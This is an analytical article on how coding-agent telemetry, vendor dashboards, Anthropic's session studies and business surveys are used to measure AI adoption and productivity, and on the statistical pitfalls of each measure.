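# Coding-agent telemetry as evidence of AI adoption and productivity

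## What coding-agent telemetry records and what it is used to show

Coding-agent telemetry is the data that AI programming tools automatically record about their own use. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to pursue a goal someone has given it. The software around it logs who started it and when, which edits the user kept, and how many tokens (the units of text that vendors count and bill for) the language model read and wrote. Employers use these logs to help decide whether a tool is worth its price. AI companies publish summaries of the logs, and economists use them to estimate how widely AI has spread through workplaces and whether it makes people more productive.

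The records are only a few years old. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers keep and share code, previewed Copilot in June 2021 as an autocomplete tool that offered to finish the line or block of code a programmer was typing. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, places the shift from completion to agents in 2024 and 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model receives the task and responds with a request, such as to search the files or run a test. The surrounding software carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user's permission, and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. The loop ends when the model's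 response marks the task as finished. One sentence from a person can therefore produce a long series of logged actions.

### The path of a code change

For example, a shop's website might round some prices wrongly. A programmer opens a session with an agent and describes the fault. The agent finds the faulty function, edits it and runs the tests. The programmer or the agent saves the edit as a commit, a labelled set of changes, and opens a pull request (PR), which asks colleagues to accept the commit into the main code. A colleague reviews the request and merges it, perhaps after sending it back once or twice. Days or weeks later, the company packages the main code as a release, and from then on customers see the right price.

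A coding agent's telemetry covers the session. The code-hosting site records commits, pull requests, reviews and merges, and only the business's sales or complaints show whether anyone benefited. Work can pile up between any two of these stages, for instance when agents open pull requests faster than colleagues can read them, so a large early gain may be small by the end.

### What the vendors' dashboards contain

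Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, shows a customer's administrators the number of daily active users and sessions, the lines of code users accepted, and the share of proposed edits they accepted. Customers who pay through its developer console also see what each person spent that month. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* adds the commits and pull requests each person created through the tool.

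A company that connects its GitHub account also gets attribution, an estimate of which merged code came from the agent. When a pull request merges, Anthropic's software compares the added lines with lines from sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. It doesn't credit the agent with code that a developer has since changed by more than 20%, and it skips automatically generated files. Anthropic calls the result deliberately conservative, which seems fair for the count of lines. The count of pull requests is less strict, because a single matching line attributes the whole request to Claude Code.

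GitHub bases its Copilot reports mostly on data sent by programmers' editors, and uses its own server data to identify active users whose editors send nothing. The reports count these users as active but show no lines of code for them, so a team whose firewall blocks this data can look like a team that opens Copilot but writes no code with it. GitHub's published field list also includes prompts sent, credits consumed, tokens used by the command-line version, and opened and merged pull requests from Copilot's cloud agent. The reports exclude chat on the GitHub website and in the mobile app.

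Cursor's *Usage Analytics* describes a third method. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, keeps a signature of every line that its autocomplete or agent suggests, then compares those signatures with the lines that the same author later commits. The matching runs on the programmer's machine, and the company stores only the line counts. Lines that don't match are counted as "Other", which includes human typing, code from a rival's agent, and AI code that an automatic formatter has rearranged. Larger customers can retrieve spending and token use by person and by model, according to *Cursor Analytics Explained*, a guide from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics.

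The vendor, the employer and the public thus each see a different part of the chain.

| Fact | Vendor of the tool | Employer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions, active users, tokens, cost | Its own product, across all its customers | Its own staff | Little beyond package downloads |
| Staff who could use the tool and do not | Only those who hold a licence | Yes, from staff lists | No |
| Commits and merged pull requests | If the customer connects its code, or if the vendor hosts it | Yes | Open repositories only |
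| Which code an agent wrote | An estimate by matching | The vendor's estimate | Only where the agent signs its work or leaves files behind |
| Sales and customer use | No | Yes | Rarely |

GitHub both sells Copilot and hosts code, so it can report pull requests even where it has no usage data from the editor. Outsiders have been able to track AI use only more recently, because autocomplete left no mark in a repository (a project's stored files and their history). Robbes and colleagues judge it essentially impossible to tell from the code whether anyone had used autocomplete. Agents sign commits, name branches after themselves and need configuration files, all of which outsiders can search for. Amplifying, a site that tracks such traces, estimated that 2.5 million public commits carried Claude's signature in the week ending August 23, 2026, down 47.7% from the week before. The site describes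 the figure as a minimum, because it misses private repositories, and as an estimate that varies between measurements. The drop is probably due more to the search behind the estimate than to a change in programmers' behavior.

### Use, heavy use, output and value

A rising line on a dashboard can be used to support four claims: that people use the tool, that they use it heavily, that they produce more, and that what they produce is worth more. It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

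An adoption rate measures what share of people use a tool, so it needs a threshold for what counts as use and a denominator. GitHub's monthly count includes anyone who used Copilot at all in the past 28 days. Its "agent adoption" figure is the number of people who tried an agent that month divided by the number of licensed users who were active that month. In a firm with 1,000 licensed programmers, of whom 400 used Copilot and 200 tried an agent, the figure is 50%. It would be 20% if the denominator were all 1,000 programmers who could have used the tool.

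An adoption rate counts all users equally, but intensity, or how much each person uses the tool, varies enormously. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, cites figures from ActivTrak, a workplace-monitoring company, showing that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. Those figures cover workers in general, and programmers may well differ. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the top 1% of Cursor users generate 30,000 to 40,000 lines a week, about as much as 45 median users combined. Michels and colleagues describe three developers who ran roughly a hundred agents at once in 2026 and received a $1.3 million bill for thirty days.

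Tokens are the usual measure of intensity, but they don't reliably reflect what the programmer achieved. About 90% of the tokens that Cursor consumes are input, mostly existing code and documentation. The same small fix can therefore use far more tokens in a large old codebase than in a new one.

Most analysts measure output by counting merged pull requests per person, often called throughput. A pull request may contain one line or a thousand, and programmers can split one into five. Dividing by the number of people can also mislead. Anthropic's chart of pull requests per user divides the day's merged pull requests by the day's active users of Claude Code. If the numerator includes everyone's pull requests, as the wording suggests, the figure for a company that merges 100 a day will fall from 5 to 2.5 as its active users grow from 20 to 40, even though nobody's output has changed.

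The dashboards lack data on the value of developers' work. Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* describes a "Value" tab with an estimated productivity lift, a cost per commit and an estimated annual value. Customers can see every formula and change any input, so the results depend on the customer's assumptions. GitHub shows the cost of Copilot, as a percentage of a salary band that the manager picks, beside pull requests per developer, but does not put a value on a pull request. Economists define productivity as the value of output per unit of input, and Michels and colleagues list mistaking volume for productivity among six patterns behind the conflicting results in this field.

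### What counts as AI-written code

In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives earlier figures of 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) quotes the wording "AI-generated and approved by engineers", so the figure presumably excludes drafts that engineers discarded. The wording leaves unclear whether the percentage is of characters, lines or whole changes.

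The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on what is counted. In a hypothetical pull request with 100 lines of ordinary code, the agent drafts 75 lines and the programmer then thoroughly rewrites 25 of those. The agent also installs a software package, which adds 300 lines to an automatically generated list of dependencies. AI wrote 75% of the code if first drafts are counted, but 50% under Anthropic's matching rules, which don't credit AI with the rewritten lines and ignore the generated file. Counting every added line, and crediting the agent with both its first drafts and the generated lines, gives 94%. Counting pull requests that contain any AI code gives 100%.

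JetBrains, which makes programming tools, publishes its formula for the AI-generated share of code, which divides committed AI-generated lines by the sum of committed AI-generated and human-written lines. Even a clearly defined share is weak evidence of output. Suppose Google's share rose from 50% to 75% by this formula. If engineers typed as many lines as before, the total amount of new code doubled. If the total stayed the same, engineers typed half as much. The share is 75% either way, and it doesn't show whether anyone needed the code.

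EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's 75% figure alongside a survey by Sonar, a code-quality company, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The gap between the two figures doesn't show how far Google is ahead, because Sonar's respondents were guessing, could include code that AI had only helped with, and came from many firms.

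By October 2026, Pichai considered the AI-written share of code no longer relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, 龙's account of a podcast interview, reports that Google's rate of rollbacks (merged changes that engineers later reverse) fell by about a third within four weeks of giving its developers a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. A rollback rate is closer to what a company cares about than a share of lines. But four weeks is short for measuring faults that may take months to surface, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes that month.

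In the autocomplete years, the standard statistic was the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers kept. Robbes and colleagues recount a study of 2,000 Copilot users in which acceptance rate was the best predictor of how productive people felt. They also cite a report from Meta that programmers accepted 22% of the suggestions from its in-house tool. A known flaw of the measure is that it omits the time people spend on suggestions they reject. In another study they recount, 21 programmers spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing code.

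With autocomplete, each acceptance reflected at least a small human judgment on a finished piece of text. An agent may write a function, run the tests, delete half the function and try again within one task. Swarmia, an engineering-analytics company, warns its customers that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code while producing a 10-line pull request. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, there is no acceptance decision to count. GitHub's count of lines suggested excludes agent edits, but its count of lines added includes them, so dividing lines added by lines suggested can give an acceptance rate above 100%.

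### Comparing people who use the tool with people who do not

A dashboard can measure throughput well without showing whether the agent raised it. Suppose a company offers an agent to all its programmers. Those who adopt it go from merging 6 pull requests a week each to 7.5, while those who decline go from 3 to 3.3.

Adopters now merge 7.5 / 3.3 = 2.27 times as many pull requests as non-adopters, an advantage of 127%. Most of that gap is a selection effect, meaning that the people who chose the agent differ from those who did not. Adopters already merged twice as many pull requests before anyone had the agent. Comparing adopters only with their own past removes this earlier gap and gives a ratio of 7.5 / 6 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. However, that comparison does not account for the 10% improvement among people without the agent, which may have come from faster test machines the company had bought.

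Difference-in-differences uses the change among non-adopters to estimate how adopters would have changed without the agent. In ratios, the calculation is (7.5 / 6) / (3.3 / 3) = 1.25 / 1.10 = 1.136, a gain of about 14%. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent, adopters would also have grown by 10%, from 6 to 6.6. Analysts can't observe that directly, so they usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier months. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but don't prove it. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in percentage or absolute terms. If both groups would have gained 0.3 pull requests a week, adopters would have reached 6.3, and the agent's effect would be 1.2 pull requests a week, or 19%.

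With many people and many weeks, researchers get the same kind of estimate from a regression with fixed effects:

log(PRs of person *i* in week *t*) = *aᵢ* + *bₜ* + *β* × (whether *i* used the agent in week *t*) + error

The term *aᵢ* is a separate intercept for each person and absorbs whatever is stable about them, such as skill or a habit of making small pull requests. The term *bₜ* does the same for each week and absorbs holidays and company-wide changes. The term *β* then includes the agent's estimated effect and the effect of anything else that changes over time for a person and correlates with their use of the agent.

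Busy weeks are the main such factor, and the distortion they cause is called activity bias. A programmer who spends one week in planning meetings and the next writing code will use the agent and merge pull requests only in the second week, so the two will rise together even if the agent contributed nothing. Neither intercept removes this bias, because the busyness is specific to that person in that week. Activity bias can also inflate the 14%. If adopters took up the agent because a product launch was coming, and the launch alone would have raised their output from 6 to 7.2, then the agent accounts only for the rise from 7.2 to 7.5, about 4%.

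Vendors' dashboards tend to offer the crudest of these comparisons. GitHub's "adoption multiplier" divides the average merged pull requests of engaged users by those of passive users. In its example, 20 / 10 = 2x, which GitHub presents as the relative impact of deeper adoption. On the invented figures above, this ratio would be 2.3x after the agent arrived, but it would already have been 2x for the same two groups before anyone used the agent. The definition of an engaged user is also a problem. A programmer counts as engaged after using a qualifying feature on two days out of 28, and Copilot's code review qualifies even when the system assigns the review automatically. Where automatic review is on, opening pull requests on two different days can therefore be enough to make someone an engaged user. The multiplier then partly compares people who open pull requests with people who do not.

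### Measuring groups instead of individuals

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. This can happen to usage counts when managers reward them, because employees can easily raise them. Some employees have run agents to climb token leaderboards. Vendors build rankings into their products. Anthropic's dashboard ranks the top ten contributors and exports the rest by name, and Cursor shows its usage leaderboard to every member of the team.

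Damon Young, of the firm PolyWise Partners, proposed a different design in August 2026. Young uses "adoption telemetry" to mean a method that infers from usage logs how far a workforce has got in changing the way it works. The method sorts people into five stages, the first of which is for those who have access but no activity. Users reach the third after using the tool in three separate weeks. The fourth requires six active weeks, with at least 60% of sessions running to 12 or more turns and at least 55% of tasks succeeding. The fifth requires meeting that standard and being active in at least 90% of the weeks since starting. The logs have to be joined to a list of everyone with access, because people who never try the tool generate no records.

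Young reports results only for groups, and withholds the overall score for groups under 50 people. Young argues that individual scores would turn the instrument into surveillance and so damage the trust that honest usage data depends on, and that works councils and privacy offices would also rightly refuse it. Young concedes that grouping does not defeat Goodhart's law. A department can fake adoption as well as a person can, though several weeks of long, successful sessions are harder to fake than a login.

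The evidence for the method is limited so far. Young tested it on six simulated populations of 167 users each. In two of them, at least 98% of users became regular users, so the two would have looked nearly the same on an ordinary dashboard. The method separated them, with 25.1% of users reaching the top two stages in one and none in the other. But Young designed the simulated failures and the thresholds together, and says the test shows that the stages can be computed, not whether they are correct for real workplaces.

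The most useful part of Young's proposal may be its stated limit, which is that every count assumes a person starts the work. Suppose a programmer who used to open five sessions a week to update software packages now has an agent do it every night on a schedule. The programmer's session count drops to zero, as it would if they had given up on the tool, and Young's method would classify this as a relapse. Young suggests instead recording whether each piece of the agent's work went through without review, or whether a person accepted it, overrode it, had to take it over or abandoned it midway. Few production systems keep the link this requires between an agent's output and what a person later did to it. The meaning of these records would also depend on how the system was designed, since a high rate of unreviewed completions is a success if the employer meant the agent to work alone, but a warning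 if people were supposed to check its work.

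## Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions

In June 2026 Anthropic released *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a study of what people do with Claude Code when they start and steer the work themselves. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Unlike a dashboard, it uses the text of each session, including the user's requests and the agent's commands, to estimate what the person wanted and whether they got it.

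In an earlier, coarser analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, Anthropic classed 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation, in which the AI performs the task directly, compared with 49% on its chat site, Claude.ai. The 2026 study separately measures the work, the worker and the result.

### How a transcript becomes a statistic

To classify sessions, Anthropic gives each transcript to a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a written question and a set of possible answers. One such classifier chooses which of nine kinds of work best describes the session, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analyzing data. Another infers the user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents the user mentions. Anthropic instructs it not to treat coding as a sign of a programming job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in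 contracts counts as a lawyer.

A third classifier rates the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gives directions, what they ask Claude to check, and who tends to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner, and an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

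Anthropic's software then adds up the labels, and the researchers see a total only if it covers a minimum number of different users. They never read the transcripts. This protects users, but it also means nobody can check a doubtful label against the session. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies but depended on the company to collect the data.

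The study measures success in two ways:

- *Judged success* means that a classifier has read the whole transcript and concluded that the person did what they set out to do. The other possible verdicts are partial success, failure and no clear goal.
- *Verified success* means judged success plus at least one hard signal in the transcript, such as a matching commit or pull request, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

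A session counts as a "verified" success based on evidence in the session itself, and nobody inspected the code afterward. Suppose an agent corrects a shop's faulty prices and the user closes the window without replying. The session may be a judged success, but it is not a verified one unless the agent ran the tests or saved a commit. If the user writes that the prices now look right, the session can count as verified even if nobody has tested anything.

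Anthropic checked its classifier's labels for the type of work against Claude Code's telemetry. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the logs. This is good evidence for that label, but it doesn't show how many code-changing sessions the classifier labelled as something else. Logs provide less direct evidence of a user's expertise or purpose. Anthropic reports that its classifiers' results generally correlate with telemetry in the expected directions and agree with a strong reference model on most sessions. Agreement with another model is a modest standard, since both models can make the same mistake.

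### Changes in the work

In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts, and Claude takes around ten actions in response to each. Users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude makes about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

The mix of work shifted quickly. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions in October to 19% in April. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together roughly doubled to 20%.

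The drop in bug-fixing from 33% of sessions in October to 19% in April doesn't show that people fixed fewer bugs. If users ran 100 sessions in October and 200 in April, the number of bug-fixing sessions would have risen from 33 to 38. Each session also gets only one label, so a session in which an agent builds a feature and repairs its own mistakes counts as building. Better agents could therefore lower the share of sessions labeled as bug-fixing without reducing the amount of bug-fixing.

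The study also reports a 27% rise in the estimated value of the average session. A model estimates what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and Anthropic calibrates the estimates against a public dataset of real job postings. Estimated values rose by about 43% for building, 34% for operating and 32% for fixing, so the change in the mix of work doesn't explain the whole rise. Anthropic considers the dollar amounts too coarse to take literally and uses them to compare tasks over time.

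The estimated value of a session is a price for the work people brought to Claude Code. It does not measure productivity gains, because it leaves out the value of what people got and the hours and money they spent. Suppose a programmer used to split a $200 job into five $40 sessions and now hands over the whole job in one. The average value of a session has risen fivefold, but the programmer has completed the same $200 of work. A failed $200 session also has the same estimated price as a successful one.

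### Expertise and success

Anthropic's main finding is that people who understand their task do better with the agent, and that most of the benefit comes from basic competence. The figures below exclude the 7.7% of sessions without a clear goal, and compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users with the same broad type of occupation. A session "hits trouble" when the transcript has strong evidence of a problem, such as failed tests, repeated attempts or an annoyed user.

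| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failure after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The same transcript supplies both the expertise rating and the outcome, a weakness the controls can't remove. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert and is also more likely to get the passing test that turns a judged success into a verified one. A session that goes badly may also make its user look less competent. The first problem matters less for partial success, which needs no hard signal, and novices still trail by about 14 points on that measure. Expertise probably helps, but the doubling in verified success may overstate its effect.

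The controls do make a difference to how much Claude does per prompt. An expert's prompt typically leads to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. After adjusting for the work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model family, Anthropic finds that each step up the expertise scale is associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the words, whereas the raw ratios are 2.4 and 5.3. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from the tasks experts choose and the circumstances in which they work.

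Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, and each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers scored slightly higher than programmers. Anthropic suggests that directing people may be good practice for directing an agent, or that managers are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. The people in other occupations who use a coding agent are a selected group, so the small gap doesn't mean that lawyers in general, for example, could program almost as well as programmers.

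### The people and sessions outside the sample

The study includes only Claude Code users, so it can't be used to estimate adoption rates, such as the share of lawyers who use Claude Code. It also leaves out programmers who use a competing agent instead. The sample averages only 1.7 sessions per person, so its monthly trends mostly compare different groups of users. New users with bigger projects could raise the average value even if nobody changed their habits.

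The study also excludes Claude Code sessions in third-party code editors and non-interactive sessions, which are started by other software. Anthropic says the non-interactive sessions make up a substantial share of activity. Excluding them could affect the headline trend, because the sample misses any bug-fixing that a team hands to a scheduled agent.

The classifier could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. The rest may well differ, since a session with no trace of the user's job is more likely to be short or personal. Anthropic also does not know whether anyone kept the code, and a commit counts as a hard signal even if a colleague later rejects it.

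### How use spreads between places and businesses

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude usage, applies the same kind of classification to chats and to the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The newest edition, from June 2026, replaces the one-week samples of earlier editions with continuous sampling and links about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Of the respondents, 86% said AI made their work faster. But Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, which employ 4% of US workers.

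The new edition also gives a reason to interpret token counts cautiously. Conversations about better-paid work generally use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

For geographic spread, the Index uses a ratio that Anthropic (2026) defines in its January edition:

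usage index = (a place's share of Claude use) / (its share of the working-age population)

Denmark's index of 2.1 means its people use Claude about twice as much as expected for a population its size. Among US states, the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use.

To estimate how fast states were converging, Anthropic compared each state's index in August 2025 with its index in November:

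ln(index in November) = *α* + *β* × ln(index in August) + error

If *β* is 1, the gaps persist, and the lower it is, the faster they close. Anthropic's simplest estimate was 0.77, which implies that gaps halve about every eight months. A state that starts at 2 would be at about 1.09 after two years. A *β* of 0.99, which Anthropic takes as typical of important twentieth-century technologies, implies that gaps take 17 years to halve. Random error in the August figures would make convergence look faster than it is, because states that scored too high by chance tend to score lower the next time. Anthropic estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years, but warned that three months of data could not rule out a much slower pace.

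Data from February 2026 showed the slower pace, and Anthropic (2026) lengthened the estimate to between five and nine years. Use per person also became more unequal across countries, as the 20 countries with the highest use increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. The index doesn't measure growth in AI use, because every state's index would stay the same if use halved in all of them. It also combines adoption with intensity, so a few very heavy users can raise a small state's score.

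There is less evidence on businesses. The API data show what businesses automate with Claude, but not how many do so. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 46% of API traffic and office administration 13%. By February, the shares for automated sales outreach and for trading and market monitoring had at least doubled. These are shares of requests, so one company with a busy system could account for much of a change. Claude Code also splits a job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each call as a separate task.

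The February edition also found that conversations were successful about 5 percentage points more often among people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and 4 with further controls for model, country and type of use. Practice may explain the gap, but people who got poor results are also more likely to have left, and Anthropic sees only those who stayed.

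### From transcripts to economic growth

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses chats to estimate how much time AI saves. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, not Claude Code, and asked Claude to estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. The saving is the difference between the two times as a share of the time without AI. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the average saving was about 80%. In the most extreme example, Claude estimated that work on a school curriculum would have taken 4.5 hours, and the user finished in 11 minutes, a saving of 96%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has also estimated time savings from transcripts, using those of coding agents.

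Anthropic tested the first kind of estimate on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. The gap was wider on a measure that also reflects the size of the differences (0.46 against 0.67), because Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test doesn't cover the user's time with AI. That time is harder to observe because people also check, correct and rewrite Claude's work after they close the chat, which reduces the time saved.

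To get from tasks to the whole economy, Anthropic uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small efficiency gain in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's weight in the economy. The calculation is:

total gain = sum over tasks of (occupation's share of US wages) × (task's share of working time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

Claude also estimated how workers divide their time among tasks. Anthropic assumes no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. It spreads the total gain over ten years and gets an extra 1.8% of labor productivity growth a year, which would roughly double the average US rate since 2019. Software developers account for 19% of the gain.

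This result depends mostly on how much time AI saves on a task and how much of the economy's work it reaches. An 80% saving means working five times as fast, and ln(5) is about 1.61. If Claude saved that much time on every task it affects, those tasks would have to make up about 11% of US wages to yield 1.8% a year. With the same coverage and a saving of 26%, which Anthropic cites from earlier randomized trials as one of their results, the figure would be about 0.3% a year. The calculation also assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, that AI doesn't improve in that time, and that its work is as good as a professional's. Assuming no improvement probably makes the estimate too low, and the other two assumptions probably make it too high.

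Anthropic later relaxed the assumption about quality. It cut its forecast by roughly half in the January 2026 Index after counting Claude's errors on complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* puts the new figure at about 1.0 percentage point a year. To its credit, Anthropic published the less flattering number. But the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary to users and investors, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out. It also supplied the tool, the data and the model that estimated the savings.

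### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic is both vendor and employer when its own staff use Claude Code, so it can follow their work beyond the session. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. On average, respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it, up from the 28% and 20% they recalled for a year earlier. In the transcripts, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 in six months.

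Merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% after Anthropic adopted Claude Code, which Anthropic regards as rough support for the 50% figure. The support is weak because the comparison is between two periods at a fast-changing company and doesn't account for the size of the pull requests. Anthropic also acknowledges that the survey's answers weren't anonymous, that half the respondents had volunteered through internal chat channels, and that enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

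Employees surveyed said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without it, which complicates any estimate of time saved. Much of this work was useful, such as extra tests and small internal tools, but presumably nobody had thought it worth doing by hand. If Claude builds a chart in ten minutes that would have taken three hours, but nobody would have spent those three hours, then it hasn't saved them. The benefit is the value of the chart, which may be much less than the value of three hours' work.

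Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, looked at the company again a year later. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio measures intensity only loosely because, as 박 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, it adds together the hours of agents running side by side and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study estimates that reading a week's agent output in engineering and research would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

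The study's more informative comparison follows 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who didn't. It uses fixed effects for each person and month, and dates adoption from the first month in which someone ran at least five agent sessions. Engineers added substantially more code after adoption. The authors caution that the timing of adoption wasn't random. Their definition could also introduce activity bias, since a big coding project can bring an engineer to five sessions and increase the amount of code they add in the same month.

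Wilmers and colleagues also checked what later happened to the code, which the study of customers' sessions could not do. They compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and folder, and found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reverted it. This is fairly good evidence that the extra code at Anthropic was not mostly bad code that soon had to be removed. However, engineers may have given the agents the easier parts, and code can survive because nobody has looked at it.

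## Surveys and public GitHub traces as counts of adoption

Vendors' logs can't show how many people or firms in a country use AI to write code, so researchers survey people or search public GitHub projects for signs of AI use. A survey can reach people who never use AI, but its results depend on who answers and how they understand the questions. GitHub's public records show actual work, but only from people who publish their code.

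### The Census Bureau's count of businesses

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses with employees and sends its questionnaire to about a sixth of them every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The figure for September 21 to October 4, 2026 was 24.6%, according to a chart in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied.

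Part of the rise comes from a change in the question. The Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, explains that the Bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions" in November 2025. The measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18%. A shoe retailer whose in-house programmers used a coding agent could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The rate rose 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, presumably because AI was more often part of what professional services firms sold.

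With the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later. Most of the increase came after early May, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% from December until then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averages six surveys up to October and gets 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Willison also reports that the September 2026 executive order on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, has affected the Bureau. If that term replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the questionnaire, the series could break again.

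None of these figures is specific to programming. The Bureau's closest measure comes from a supplement it ran from November 2025 to February 2026, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes. Of the businesses that used AI, 41% used it in IT. Since about 18% of businesses used AI, roughly 7% of all businesses used it in IT, and some of those will have used it for a help desk rather than for code. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied. That gave the Bureau some 117,000 responses, but a large sample doesn't correct for any difference between firms that reply and firms that don't.

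### Firms, workers and programmers

Surveys taken around the end of 2025 put US adoption anywhere from 18% to 78%.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Businesses | The same | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of workers |
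| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Senior executives | Text generation with large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Senior executives | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% |

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from the unit being counted, so very different figures can all be correct. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 200 each, with 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones using AI. The share of firms using AI is then 17%. But those 17 firms employ 1,645 of the 2,450 workers, so the rate weighted by employment is 67%. If half the workers in those firms use AI themselves, a survey of all workers would give a rate of 34%. If 100 of the workers are programmers and 90 of them use AI, a survey of programmers would give 90%.

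Allen considers units and samples the biggest reason for the differences. This is convincing for the gap between firms and workers, but less so for the gap between the two surveys of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the employment-weighted Census rate at 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys' rates of 18% and 78%. The rest must come mostly from the questions and the people answering them. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty shows executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning, and the list may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. In the Census survey, by contrast, 10% to 11% of respondents say they do not know.

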